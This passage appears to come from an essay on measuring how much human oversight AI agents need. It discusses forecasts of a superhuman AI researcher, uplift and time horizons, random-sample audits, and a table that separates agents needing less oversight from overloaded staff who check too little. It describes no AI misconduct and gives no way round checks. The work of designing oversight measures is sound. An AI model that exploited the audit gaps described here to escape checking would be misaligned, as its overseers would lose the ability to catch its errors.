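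A superhuman researcher, as the forecast defines it, wouldn't guarantee so low a share. The definition compares an all-AI team with an all-human team, and a company that preferred the AI team might still get the best results from a mixed one. It might also keep people in charge of checking because it doesn't trust the AI's motives, however skilled the AI is. Lifland and colleagues believe that companies are not on track to align such a system with the goals its developers intend, and they call for a pause or a deliberate slowdown. If companies followed that advice, the arrival of very capable AI researchers would lead to more human oversight for a while.

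The forecast doesn't rest on time horizons either. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in August, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, that it is unclear what horizon an AI would need before a company preferred it to all its human programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They favour measuring uplift, or how many times faster AI makes engineers. They extrapolate doublings in the gain over working without AI, so a rise in uplift from 1.5 to 2 counts as one doubling because the gain goes from 0.5 to 1. Uplift is a better guide to supervision than a horizon is, because it includes the time people spend on oversight. An engineer with an uplift of ten spends at most six minutes, including both oversight and work by hand, on what would take an hour without AI.

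### What a sharp fall in oversight would require

Even without a superhuman AI researcher, the total amount of human oversight could fall steeply in work where demand is limited and a machine can judge most of the result. Specifying each task would also have to take less time, for example because agents learn a company's unwritten rules from its past decisions. The law and the company's own rules would have to let people skip checks that are no longer worth doing.

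Sampling is the most promising way to supervise large volumes of work, because the sample needn't grow with the volume. If people check 300 randomly chosen tasks and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%, whether the agents did 3,000 tasks or three million. As long as the tasks are alike, a company could give its agents a thousand times as much work without spending more hours on audits. But it would have to tolerate the errors outside the sample, and at an error rate of 0.5%, three million tasks would contain 15,000 errors.

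A company can't tell from total oversight hours alone whether its agents now need less oversight, because hours also fall when tired or overloaded people stop checking properly. The table compares what a company would see if its agents needed less oversight, if its staff were checking as much as their hours allowed, and if its staff were checking too little.

| Measurement | Agents need less oversight | Staff are at their limit | Staff check too little |
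|---|---|---|---|
| Total hours of oversight | Fall | Stay high | Fall |
| Checking time as pieces get longer | Hardly rises | Rises steadily | Hardly rises |
| Finished work waiting for a person | Little | A growing queue | Little |
| Serious faults found in a careful audit of accepted work | Few | Few | Many |

Only the audit can show whether a company's agents need less oversight or its staff check too little. The auditors would have to be people with enough time and no stake in the result, and they would also need to check work that AI reviewers had passed. The company should also record how many human hours the delegated work would have taken, because otherwise a fall in oversight could just mean it delegated less.

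Repeating these measurements on a fixed set of tasks with each new model would also give an estimate of *a*. If horizons grow tenfold in a year and checking per hour of work falls to about a tenth, *a* is close to 0. If checking per hour falls only to a third, *a* is about 0.5. A superhuman researcher would instead show up as a rapid fall in the share of checks that people do, including checks on research plans and other work that no test covers, while audits continued to find few faults.
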